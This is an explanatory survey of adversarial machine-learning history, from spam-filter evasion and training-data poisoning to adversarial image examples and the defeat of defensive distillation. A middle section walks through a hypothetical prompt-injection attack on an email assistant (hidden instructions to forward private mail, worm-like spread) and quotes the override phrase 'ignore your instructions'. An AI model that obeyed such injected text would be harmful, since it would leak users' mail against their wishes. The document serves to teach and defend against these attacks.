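# Machine-learning security research and its move into industry teams

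## What machine-learning security studies

Machine-learning security, known academically as adversarial machine learning, is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The systems range from email spam filters, where the field began, to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text to produce text of their own. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in the field posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

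### Learning from the past, with an opponent

In machine learning, a programmer chooses a flexible mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than writing the rules directly as in ordinary programming. An algorithm then tunes those numbers until the function makes few mistakes on a set of examples, called the training data. The result is a model. Its developers test it on examples they held back from training and use the error rate to predict how well it will do in use. This prediction is only good if future inputs resemble past ones or, in statistical terms, if both come from the same probability distribution. That is a fair assumption for a model that reads postcodes on envelopes, because handwriting varies but people don't change theirs to make the sorting machine fail.

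Computer security deals with attackers who study a defence, find what it misses and devise new attacks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of machine-learning security, describes two ways to respond to them. In a reactive arms race, the attacker analyses a system and crafts an attack, the designer analyses the attack and adds a countermeasure, and the cycle repeats. This leaves the designer exposed to every attack that nobody has seen before. A proactive designer identifies the relevant threats and simulates them before release, adds countermeasures where they seem worthwhile, and repeats the process.

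A model's average error rate on typical inputs doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to find an input the model misjudges. A filter that misjudges one message in a hundred works reasonably well on ordinary mail, but a sender who finds one of those messages can send it a million times, with an error rate of 100 per cent. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend a security evaluation curve, which plots a model's accuracy against the strength of the attack, such as how much an attacker may change each input. In their example of two hypothetical classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories), the one that is more accurate on clean inputs loses accuracy faster as the attack grows stronger, so a buyer who looked only at clean inputs would choose the one more vulnerable to attack.

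Cryptographers can prove, under stated conditions, that certain schemes are secure, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that nobody has such proofs for widely used learning algorithms. They add that theorists have begun to prove limits on what some popular defences can achieve. Engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work, so a serious attempt to break a defence is often the best evidence anyone has about it. This partly explains why so much of the field consists of attacks.

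### Three kinds of work

People use "AI security" for at least three jobs. One is attacking and defending learned models, which is machine-learning security proper. Another is using models to do security work, such as sifting alerts from a company's network or looking for flaws in software. The third is conventional security for everything around a model, including the servers it runs on, the code that calls it, and the file that holds its weights. A single team at an AI company may do all three, but they require different skills and different measures of success.

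Model theft shows how machine-learning security differs from ordinary computer security. A rival can break into a company's server with a stolen password and copy the model's weights file. The remedy is better passwords and stricter access rules, as it would be for a payroll file. The rival can also open an ordinary account, send the model many questions, and train an imitation on the answers. Access rules don't stop this, because account holders are allowed to question the model.

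Vassilev and colleagues define adversarial machine learning by mechanism. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems, and they leave attacks on the underlying platforms to older cybersecurity taxonomies. NIST's preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile (December 2025), which is voluntary guidance for organisations, instead divides the field by purpose into three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, defending networks with AI, and thwarting attacks that use AI. According to *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin Procter, the area on securing AI includes supply chains and infrastructure, so it overlaps considerably with conventional security, while the area on thwarting attacks covers threats such as deepfakes that target a company's staff. This division may help a manager allocate a budget, but it is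 less useful for judging whether a particular defence works, because a badly configured server and a model that misreads a doctored image fail for quite different reasons.

Conventional tools that monitor networks, individual machines and logins may also miss prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows them against its user's wishes. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents raised this concern, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also worried that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because a model may produce different outputs under similar conditions.

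### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, nobody can say definitively whether a system is secure. Biggio and Roli build theirs from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

Researchers first classify an attacker's goal by the kind of damage involved. An integrity violation gets something past the system without disrupting its normal operation. An availability violation stops legitimate users from using the system. A privacy violation reveals information about the system, its users or its data. Biggio and Roli also classify goals by whether the attacker has particular targets and whether the attacker needs a specific wrong answer. For example, one attacker may need a model to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, while another may accept any misreading. For generative models, which produce text or images rather than labels,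 Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where the attacker wants help that the model's owner has tried to block.

Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data D, the features X (the properties of an input that the model uses), the learning algorithm f together with the quantity it minimises in training, and the trained parameters w. They write this as θ = (D, X, f, w) and put a hat on any component that the attacker has to estimate. An attacker who knows the features and the algorithm but not the data or the parameters has θ = (D̂, X, f, ŵ). She can collect similar data, train a substitute model on it, and develop an attack against the substitute that often works on the real target too.

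Capability covers what the attacker can alter. She may be able to influence the training data, or she may control only the inputs to a trained model. Her changes must also preserve the purpose of the attack. For example, a malware writer can pad a program with instructions that never run, but she can't delete the code that does the damage.

With these things fixed, the attack becomes an optimisation problem. Let S be the attacker's starting material, Φ(S) the set of altered versions within her capability, and A(S′, θ) a score for how well the version S′ serves her goal, given what she knows. The best attack is

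S* ∈ arg max A(S′, θ), over all S′ in Φ(S),

which is to say the permitted version with the highest score. In practice nobody can write down Φ for everything a con artist might put in an email. The formula does make plain how a defender can flatter a result, though: shrink Φ, or assume an attacker who knows less, and the same model looks safer.

### An email assistant

An assistant that runs on a language model might read and summarise a user's incoming mail, and send and forward messages. When the user asks what came in this morning, the software combines the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and the text of the new messages, and passes them to the model. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of such applications to this step, because it does not keep data and instructions in separate channels. If a stranger's email contains an instruction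 to forward all invoices to another address, that instruction reaches the model by the same route as the user's request.

Suppose the stranger wants to read the user's private mail. Her goal is a privacy violation against one target, and it requires a specific error, because the assistant must forward the right messages to the right address. She hasn't seen the weights or the system prompt, but she can guess that the assistant summarises mail, and if the company sells it to the public, she can open an account and practise on her own inbox. She can send any text she likes, but she can't edit the system prompt, the user's question or the model. Her message also has to get past the spam filter, and ideally a user who opens it won't notice the instructions. Vassilev and colleagues list some ways to hide them, such as putting them in a part of the message that isn't displayed, or writing them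 in an encoding that the model can decode and most people can't read.

Attackers can also use injected instructions for other goals. Vassilev and colleagues report demonstrations in which such instructions made a model summarise its sources wrongly, and others in which they made the model do a time-consuming task before answering, which is an attack on availability. A malicious message could also make an assistant send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list, and so spread like a computer worm.

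All this detail earns its keep once somebody proposes a defence. If the assistant can't send anything until the user clicks a button, the forwarding attack becomes a good deal harder. The false summary goes through exactly as before. And a different attacker calls for a different threat model, even though the product is the same:

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Capability | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
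| Stranger who writes to the user | Obtain the user's private mail | That a model handles the inbox | Sends messages | Prompt injection |
| Account holder | Obtain help that the company forbids | The model's answers | Types requests directly | Jailbreak |
| Rival company | Obtain a copy of the model | The model's answers | Sends many queries | Model extraction |
| Author of public web pages | Make the model misbehave on a chosen phrase | That the company trains on web text | Publishes pages | Poisoning |

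A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse. Safeguards are the filters, training and monitoring a company adds to prevent such misuse.

### Basic vocabulary

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model misjudges it, and the changed input is an adversarial example. For a classifier that gives every category a score s, Biggio and Roli have the attacker look for an input x′, within a set distance of the original x, that makes

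max s_l(x′) − s_k(x′), over all categories l other than k,

as large as possible, where k is the correct category. In words, she wants the strongest wrong answer to beat the right one by the widest margin. Many people suppose that an adversarial example has to be the smallest change that works. Biggio and Roli call this the main misconception about evasion. An attacker with room for a larger change has every reason to use it if that makes the mistake more certain.

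In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants or alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The misbehaviour may be general, or it may appear only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, in which case it is called a backdoor.

Model extraction means copying a model, or learning its parameters, from its answers to queries. Training-data extraction recovers text or images that a model memorised in training. If the email company had trained its model on customers' mail, an attacker might recover some of that mail with the right prompts.

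A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, a black-box attack works only by querying it, and a range of "gray-box" settings falls between the two. Attackers rarely have full knowledge, but Vassilev and colleagues defend the white-box assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attack is completely black-box, because an attacker has to know roughly what information a model uses before she can influence it. For example, if a malware detector classifies programs by their behavior when run, adding code that never runs will not help an attacker evade it.

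In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the specific defence and tailors the attack to beat it. Biggio and Roli argue that surviving any other attack proves little, because resistance to an attack meant for another system doesn't show whether the defence can resist a stronger one meant for this system. If the email company blocks every message that contains the words "ignore your instructions", for example, an adaptive attacker rephrases them. Vassilev and colleagues want the inventors of a defence to try to break it themselves. They add that this is difficult and slow, so inventors often test less rigorously than they should, and new defences look very powerful until somebody else attacks them.

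A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. AI companies now employ red teams. Vassilev and colleagues use "red teaming" slightly more broadly, for any structured testing that looks for flaws in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour. Outsiders who find a flaw customarily follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the system's owner privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing. Someone who discovered the forwarding attack, for example, would write to the email company, agree on a publication date, and keep the attack message private until then.

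## Attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors, 2004 to 2013

Biggio and Roli trace machine-learning security to work on email spam in 2004. They call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, the date many papers give, when researchers drew wide attention by fooling deep networks with images altered too slightly for people to notice. Spam filters were an obvious place to start, because they were learned models in everyday use and spammers lost money when the filters worked. By August 2003 the programmer Paul Graham, whose essays had popularised statistical filters, was already seeing spam designed to get past them. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) saw only two ways for spammers to do this, which were to add more good words or use fewer bad ones. Spammers were trying both with little success so far, and his own filter still caught over 99.7 per cent of spam.

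### Adding good words

Most statistical filters of the time used a method called naive Bayes. The filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and gives the word a weight:

weight(w) = log [ P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate) ]

Words that suggest spam get positive weights, and words that suggest legitimate mail get negative ones. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the others.

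Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 2.5. It gives "prize" a weight of 2.0, which means the word is about seven times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and "free" a weight of 1.5. A message with both words scores 3.5 and is blocked. The spammer leaves the sales pitch unchanged and adds "meeting" (−0.7) and "minutes" (−0.5), which lowers the score to 2.3, so the message passes.

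Spammers can't see the weights a filter assigns to words. Graham argued in 2002 that they also can't guess the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail, because these are the names of friends and the vocabulary of a job, which differ for each recipient. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) observed that two companies selling other kinds of filter said added words could defeat Bayesian filters, while Graham and a company selling a Bayesian filter said they could not.

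Graham-Cumming had tested attacks on POPFile, his own open-source spam filter, and presented the results at the MIT Spam Conference in 2004. He first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04 per cent of the altered messages got through. He then added a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it, so that the attacker could learn which messages got through. Whenever one did, he trained a second Bayesian filter on the random words it contained. After 10,000 messages to a single user, the second filter had identified a small set of words that would get a spam message past the first.

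Graham-Cumming concluded that this attack "worked, but was impractical", since a mail program that doesn't load remote images defeats it. He had nonetheless used one learned model to attack another using only the target's decisions, which researchers would now call a black-box attack. Graham-Cumming was not an academic. His 2004 conference talk, *What Spammers Are Doing to Get Around Bayesian Filtering*, gave his affiliation as Electric Cloud, a software company.

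### Filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, put the contest into mathematics. All five authors worked at the University of Washington. They described a game between a classifier, which gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones, and an adversary, who gains when spam gets through but pays for every change he makes to a message. Call the amount by which a message exceeds the threshold its gap. The adversary's problem is then to

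minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total reduction in score ≥ gap.

In the example above, the gap is 1.0. Adding "meeting" alone takes off only 0.7, but adding both words takes off 1.2. If each added word costs one unit, the spammer adds both when a delivered message is worth more than 2 units to him. With many words and different costs, the problem becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly, but the paper gives a fast approximation.

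The classifier then checks whether a spammer would have produced each message that scores below the threshold by disguising one that scored above it. If so, it adds the probability of the original spam to its estimate for the disguised version. An ordinary filter would pass "Prize free meeting minutes", but this one treats it as the easiest disguise for "prize free".

Dalvi and colleagues tested two ways of altering spam to evade a filter, adding words and replacing words with synonyms, on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the adversary could add up to 20 words, it missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the adversary used synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the adversary-aware filter missed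 164.

These results make the defence look stronger than it is. The game gives each player full knowledge of the other's costs and rewards, and the adversary believes he still faces the ordinary filter. The new filter therefore beat the strategy it was designed to beat, but the researchers did not test it against an attacker who adapted to it. When they ran the game for many rounds, it never stabilised. Spammers overused "good" words, the ones the filter associated with legitimate mail, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as good. The spammers then dropped those words, and a round later the filter treated them as good again.

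### Counting queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked what an attacker could learn by experiment. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. She can send any message to a test account and see whether it arrives. She also has a cost function a(x), which measures how far a message x departs from the one she would ideally send. Write c(x) = 0 when the filter passes x. Her target is the minimal adversarial cost,

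MAC(c, a) = min a(x), over all x with c(x) = 0,

and the question is whether she can reach it with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. For filters that add up word weights, where every word changed costs the same, Lowd and Meek proved that she can always get within twice the minimum. Yet merely determining whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. The attacker doesn't need one. She wants a cheap message that passes, and she can find it without reconstructing the filter.

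The method depends on starting from a message that scores close to the threshold. If the spammer in the example adds "minutes" to the original message, the score drops from 3.5 to 3.0, but the filter still blocks it and he learns nothing. If he starts from "prize free meeting", which scores 2.8, adding "minutes" gets the message through and he knows he has found a good word. So the attacker first looks for a message that the filter only just blocks, then tries words on it one at a time.

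In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how well adding words to spam gets it past a filter. They tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. Both add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The attacker who sent no queries to the filter picked words that were common in ordinary English text and rare in a spam archive. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

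| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No queries, best word list | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Best good words found | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

The results in the top row depend on luck, because an attacker without feedback wouldn't know which word list to choose. The list that worked best against naive Bayes, drawn from Reuters news articles, took 735 words to get past the maximum entropy filter. Adding random dictionary words hurt the spammer, because so much spam already contained them. The maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but an attacker who could send queries needed far fewer words to get past it. Whether 60,000 queries is too many depends on how much spam the attacker can deliver as a result. Lowd and Meek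 thought 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million past a filter, but 10,000 perhaps too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

Meek worked at Microsoft Research, and Lowd, of the University of Washington, did part of the work as a visitor there. Their study, one of the field's founding ones, already depended on a company's data. They trained their filters on 500,000 messages that users of Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, had labelled by hand. The linguistics list that Dalvi and colleagues used held fewer than 3,000.

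Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. The strongest attack reduced the amount of spam blocked by 87 per cent for the naive Bayes filter and by more than 99 per cent for the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much as before. Lowd and Meek called this experiment preliminary, and it assumes that a filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

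In 2005, as Biggio and Roli recount, spammers also began to put their text inside images to hide it from filters. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then obscured the text with noise, much as websites distort letters to keep out automated visitors.

### Attacking the training data

Retraining has its own weakness, because the people who send the mail also supply the training data. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2006), included this danger in a general classification of attacks. Its main example was an intrusion detector, a program that watches network traffic for signs of a break-in. The paper distinguished causative attacks, which influence the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe the finished model without affecting its training. It also distinguished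 violations of integrity from violations of availability.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Mis-train the detector to ignore an intrusion | Mis-train it to reject so much normal traffic that administrators switch it off |
| Exploratory | Find an intrusion it already lets past | Find inputs that it misjudges |

A third axis runs from targeted attacks, aimed at one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate ones. Most later writers call causative attacks poisoning and exploratory ones evasion, but researchers still use the scheme in their threat models. Barreno and colleagues described their proposed defences as speculative. A designer could penalise complicated models, hide information from the attacker or add randomness to the boundary between normal and suspicious. But randomness increases errors on ordinary traffic, and a model that adapts readily to new data is easier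 to mis-train.

Two years later much of the same group tried a causative availability attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In a 2004 technical report from Dalhousie University, Stern, Mason and Shepherd had described a similar attack, in which they added common English words to spam that a filter would train on. According to Graham-Cumming, the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another.

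Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), assumed an attacker who can send mail that the victim's filter later trains on. The victim correctly labels the attack messages as spam, and training then raises the spam weight of the words in them. If the messages contain "meeting" and "minutes", a colleague's note about the minutes of a meeting may end up in the junk folder.

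An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can send messages that each contain a whole dictionary. With 101 such messages in a training set of about 10,000, or 1 per cent, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter. The attack was less subtle than that percentage suggests, because each message held around 90,000 words or more. At 2 per cent of the messages, the attack text had over six times as many words as all the original mail combined.

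A focused attack needs less text, but the attacker must know more about the target message. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who tries to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid by sending spam that contains the names of the rival's products and staff. They added 300 attack messages to the training data for an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30 per cent of the words in the target message, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60 per cent of the targets. This figure is rough because there were only 20 targets.

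The group also proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact, which trains small filters with and without each new message and discards any message that clearly makes them worse. In a small trial it caught every dictionary-attack message and discarded no ordinary spam. It couldn't detect the focused attack, because that attack affects how the filter treats a message that hasn't arrived yet, and the damage doesn't show up in existing mail.

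The machine-learning conference NIPS hosted a workshop on adversarial environments for computer security in 2007, and a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* followed. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues published a fuller version of their taxonomy, *The Security of Machine Learning*, in that journal in 2010 and illustrated it with attacks on SpamBayes. The Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec) began in 2008 and became the field's regular venue.

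### Why so few networks used learned detectors

Intrusion detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it had a more basic problem than clever attackers. Researchers had published many papers on them, but network operators mostly relied on signatures, which are hand-written descriptions of known attacks. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson set out to explain the gap in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Both worked at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and had helped to build Bro, a network monitor that operators used every day.

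"Outside the Closed World" (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding things it hasn't. A spam filter trains on plenty of both spam and legitimate mail. An anomaly detector trains only on normal traffic and has to treat everything else as hostile. This assumes that its training data covered every kind of normal behaviour, which is the "closed world" of the title. Real traffic varies enormously from one hour to the next, and most of what is unusual in it is harmless.

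Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation or spam filtering. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, and a spam filter can be lenient because one more advert in the inbox does little harm. In intrusion detection, false alarms and missed attacks are both serious problems. If a detector examines ten million connections a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, someone has 10,000 false alarms to review, and a missed attack may still badly harm the organisation. When an alarm is labelled only "unusual", the analyst also has to work out what happened and what to do next.

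Sommer and Paxson thought the published results couldn't settle the matter because researchers had so little realistic data to test on. Organisations rarely share their traffic for privacy reasons, and the best-known public collections came from simulated networks of the late 1990s. They recommended that researchers narrow their goal to a specific kind of attack, explain why learning should be able to find it, and study the detector's mistakes instead of only reporting its accuracy.

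They were less concerned about evasion than the researchers at AISec. They granted that it was an interesting research problem, but argued that most attackers of the time looked for any vulnerable machine and had little reason to study one organisation's detector. This is a fair point about opportunistic attackers, but it doesn't apply to an organisation that an attacker has singled out. Their case rests more on operational experience and reasoning than on usage data, and systematic surveys of practitioners came only a decade later.

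### Following the gradient

Good-word attacks work on simple filters because each word changes the spam score by a fixed amount. The word "meeting", for example, might lower the score by 0.7 whatever else the message contains. In a nonlinear model, such as a neural network, a word's effect can depend on all the others, so there may be no fixed list of good words. Some researchers hoped this would make such models resistant to attack.

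In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Battista Biggio, Igino Corona and colleagues, at the universities of Cagliari, Potsdam and Tübingen, showed a general way round the difficulty. Let g(x) be the model's score for an input x, with high scores meaning malicious. The attacker starts from a malicious input x₀ and tries to

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max,

where d measures the size of the change and d_max is the most she will allow. To do this she computes the gradient of g, which gives, for each feature, how fast the score changes when that feature changes slightly. She takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score most, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. For a simple spam filter the gradient is just the list of word weights, the same everywhere, and the method reduces to adding good words. For a nonlinear model the list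 changes at every step, and she follows it.

Gradient descent can move the input into a region that resembles neither malicious nor legitimate data, and get stuck there. The researchers therefore added a term that pulls the input towards known legitimate examples. Biggio had already used gradients for poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), written with Blaine Nelson of the SpamBayes study and Pavel Laskov. In that attack, the attacker adjusts a training example to increase the errors of the model trained on it.

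The researchers tested the evasion attack mainly on detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting certain keywords in a file's internal structure. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF, but removing one may break the file or disable the attack, so the researchers only allowed the counts to rise. Under that restriction, they evaded linear and nonlinear support vector machines as well as neural networks. They also repeated the attack without access to the target detector by following the gradient of a substitute, and many of the resulting inputs evaded the target.

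## Adversarial examples and testing against adaptive attackers, 2013 to 2020

In 2013, Biggio and his colleagues evaded PDF detectors by following the gradient. That December, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), a group from Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal, described the same weakness in image recognition in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They came upon it outside security research, while studying deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple calculations. Part of the paper dealt with what the individual units inside a network respond to.

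They expected a good network to ignore very small changes to an image, because a tiny change can't turn a picture of a car into a picture of something else. To test this, they looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f give an image x a wrong label l of their choosing:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here m is the number of pixel values, ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, and the last condition keeps every value between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image. The problem is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss. The loss falls as the network comes closer to giving the label l.

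The search succeeded for every network and every image tested. AlexNet, a well-known network for recognising photographs, labelled a whole set of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" after changes that were hard to see. Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples, a name still in use.

Random noise was far less effective than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel made two small networks misclassify every digit. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in either network. Even with so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, a network still classified about half of them correctly.

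Many adversarial examples also transferred, meaning that an example made for one network fooled another. Between the two small networks, 6.6 per cent of examples transferred in one direction and 20.3 per cent in the other, while between two simple linear classifiers the rate reached 87.1 per cent. Some examples even fooled networks trained on entirely different images. An attacker can therefore practise on a substitute model, as Biggio's group had done with PDF detectors.

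### Why small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, all at Google, thought that adversarial examples arose because deep networks were too close to linear. Other researchers had suspected that the networks were too irregular, with pockets of error between the training examples.

A linear model, like an early spam filter, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each of n inputs by at most ε. She does best to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, each by the full ε. The score then rises by

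ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If ε = 0.02 and the weights have an average size of 0.01, the score shifts by 0.2 with 1,000 inputs and by 20 with 100,000. Both changes look much the same to a viewer, because no pixel moves by more than 2 per cent of its range. Random noise does little harm because its effects on the score mostly cancel. If all 100,000 weights have size 0.01, random changes of plus or minus 0.02 typically shift the score by about 0.06.

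Deep networks aren't linear, but their designers favour components that behave almost linearly, because these make a network easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network as linear close to the original image and used the gradient in place of the weights. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the cost that training minimises, θ stands for the network's parameters and y is the correct label. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the cost. Where Biggio's method takes many small steps, this one takes a single step, which makes it very cheap.

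The attack worked well enough to support the explanation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. That is a large ε, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them after the change. A far smaller change was enough on photographs. In the best-known example, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon after a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

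On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of 63 to 69 per cent under this single-step attack for step sizes (ε) from 2 to 32. Longer steps hardly helped, presumably because they still followed the gradient measured at the starting point.

Adversarial training became practical once adversarial examples could be generated quickly. The designer generates new examples throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and altered images equal weight, and the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. However, they measured this with the same one-step attack they had trained against. According to *Adversarial Examples*, later researchers found that networks trained this way resisted white-box attacks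 better than black-box attacks. A robust network should not show this pattern, because a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more.

### Defensive distillation

The defence that attracted most hope in these years had a short life. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation, a technique for compressing a large network into a smaller one. It depends on the last step of a classifier, the softmax, which turns the network's raw scores z, or logits, into probabilities:

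Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ / T).

T is a number called the temperature. It is normally 1, and higher values spread the probability more evenly over the categories.

Papernot and colleagues trained a network at a high temperature and recorded its probabilities for each training image. A badly written 7 might come out as 60 per cent "7" and 40 per cent "1". They then trained a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce these probabilities instead of the plain labels. They set the temperature back to 1 when using the second network. They reasoned that training on probabilities would keep it from fitting the training data too tightly, making it less sensitive to small changes in the input.

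They tested the defence with Papernot's own attack, which finds the most influential pixels and sets them to an extreme value, changing at most 112 values per image. On ordinary networks the attack produced the intended wrong label in 95.89 per cent of attempts on MNIST and 87.89 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. After distillation at T = 100, those rates fell to 0.45 and 5.11 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, and the gradients that an attacker would follow shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

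In the same month, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, defeated defensive distillation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they began by asking why Papernot's attack had failed. The derivation used to support distillation shows that a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input, but it assumes that the logits stay the same, and training changes them. A network trained at T = 100 has its logits divided by 100 before the softmax, and it compensates by making them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured the logits' average total size at 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

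When the user then sets T back to 1, these huge logits reach the softmax undivided. Suppose an ordinary network gives "7" a logit 5 higher than "1", with the other digits far behind. The probability of "1" is then about 0.7 per cent, and a small change to the image moves it measurably. In the distilled network the gap is 500 and the probability of "1" is about 10⁻²¹⁷. That is too small for the network's 32-bit numbers to represent, so the computer rounds it to zero, and usually rounds the gradient to zero as well. An attack that relies on this gradient then gets no direction in which to change the image, although an image that the network would misread may be as close as before.

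Carlini and Wagner fixed this by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient. With this and two smaller adjustments, Papernot's attack on a distilled network succeeded on 96.4 per cent of MNIST images and changed about 36 pixels on average. On a network without distillation, the adjusted attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time and needed to change 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that this comparison wasn't entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

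### A stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner followed this a month later with a general attack, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It looks for a change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ,

where

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

Z(x′) stands for the logits and t for the label the attacker wants. The inner expression measures how far the highest-scoring other label leads t. Gradient descent reduces this lead until t is ahead by a margin κ, after which f stops falling and only the size of the change matters. The constant c balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed, and the attack searches for the smallest c that works. The subscript p selects one of three measures of size: the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean length of the change, or the largest change to any one pixel.

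Because f uses the logits, its gradient doesn't vanish when the softmax is overconfident. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f and found that the best produced changes about a third as large as the worst did. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which earlier attacks had used. Its gradient is close to zero around the original image and hundreds of thousands of times larger near an adversarial example, so no single value of c works for the whole search. They also found that the logits change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version, which fits Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation.

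The attack succeeded on every image tested against distilled networks, under all three measures. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average Euclidean length of the change from 0.33 to 0.60, but a change of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, alters each by only about 1 per cent of its range. On MNIST, the distillation temperature had no visible effect on the size of the change needed. On an undefended ImageNet network, the attack could produce any label by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

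Carlini and Wagner then defeated distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network with a high margin κ, which produces images that the network misclassifies with high confidence, and tested those images on the distilled network. At κ = 40, nearly all of them fooled it too. They recommended routinely testing whether adversarial images transfer in this way, because the test works even if a defence blocks the gradient completely.

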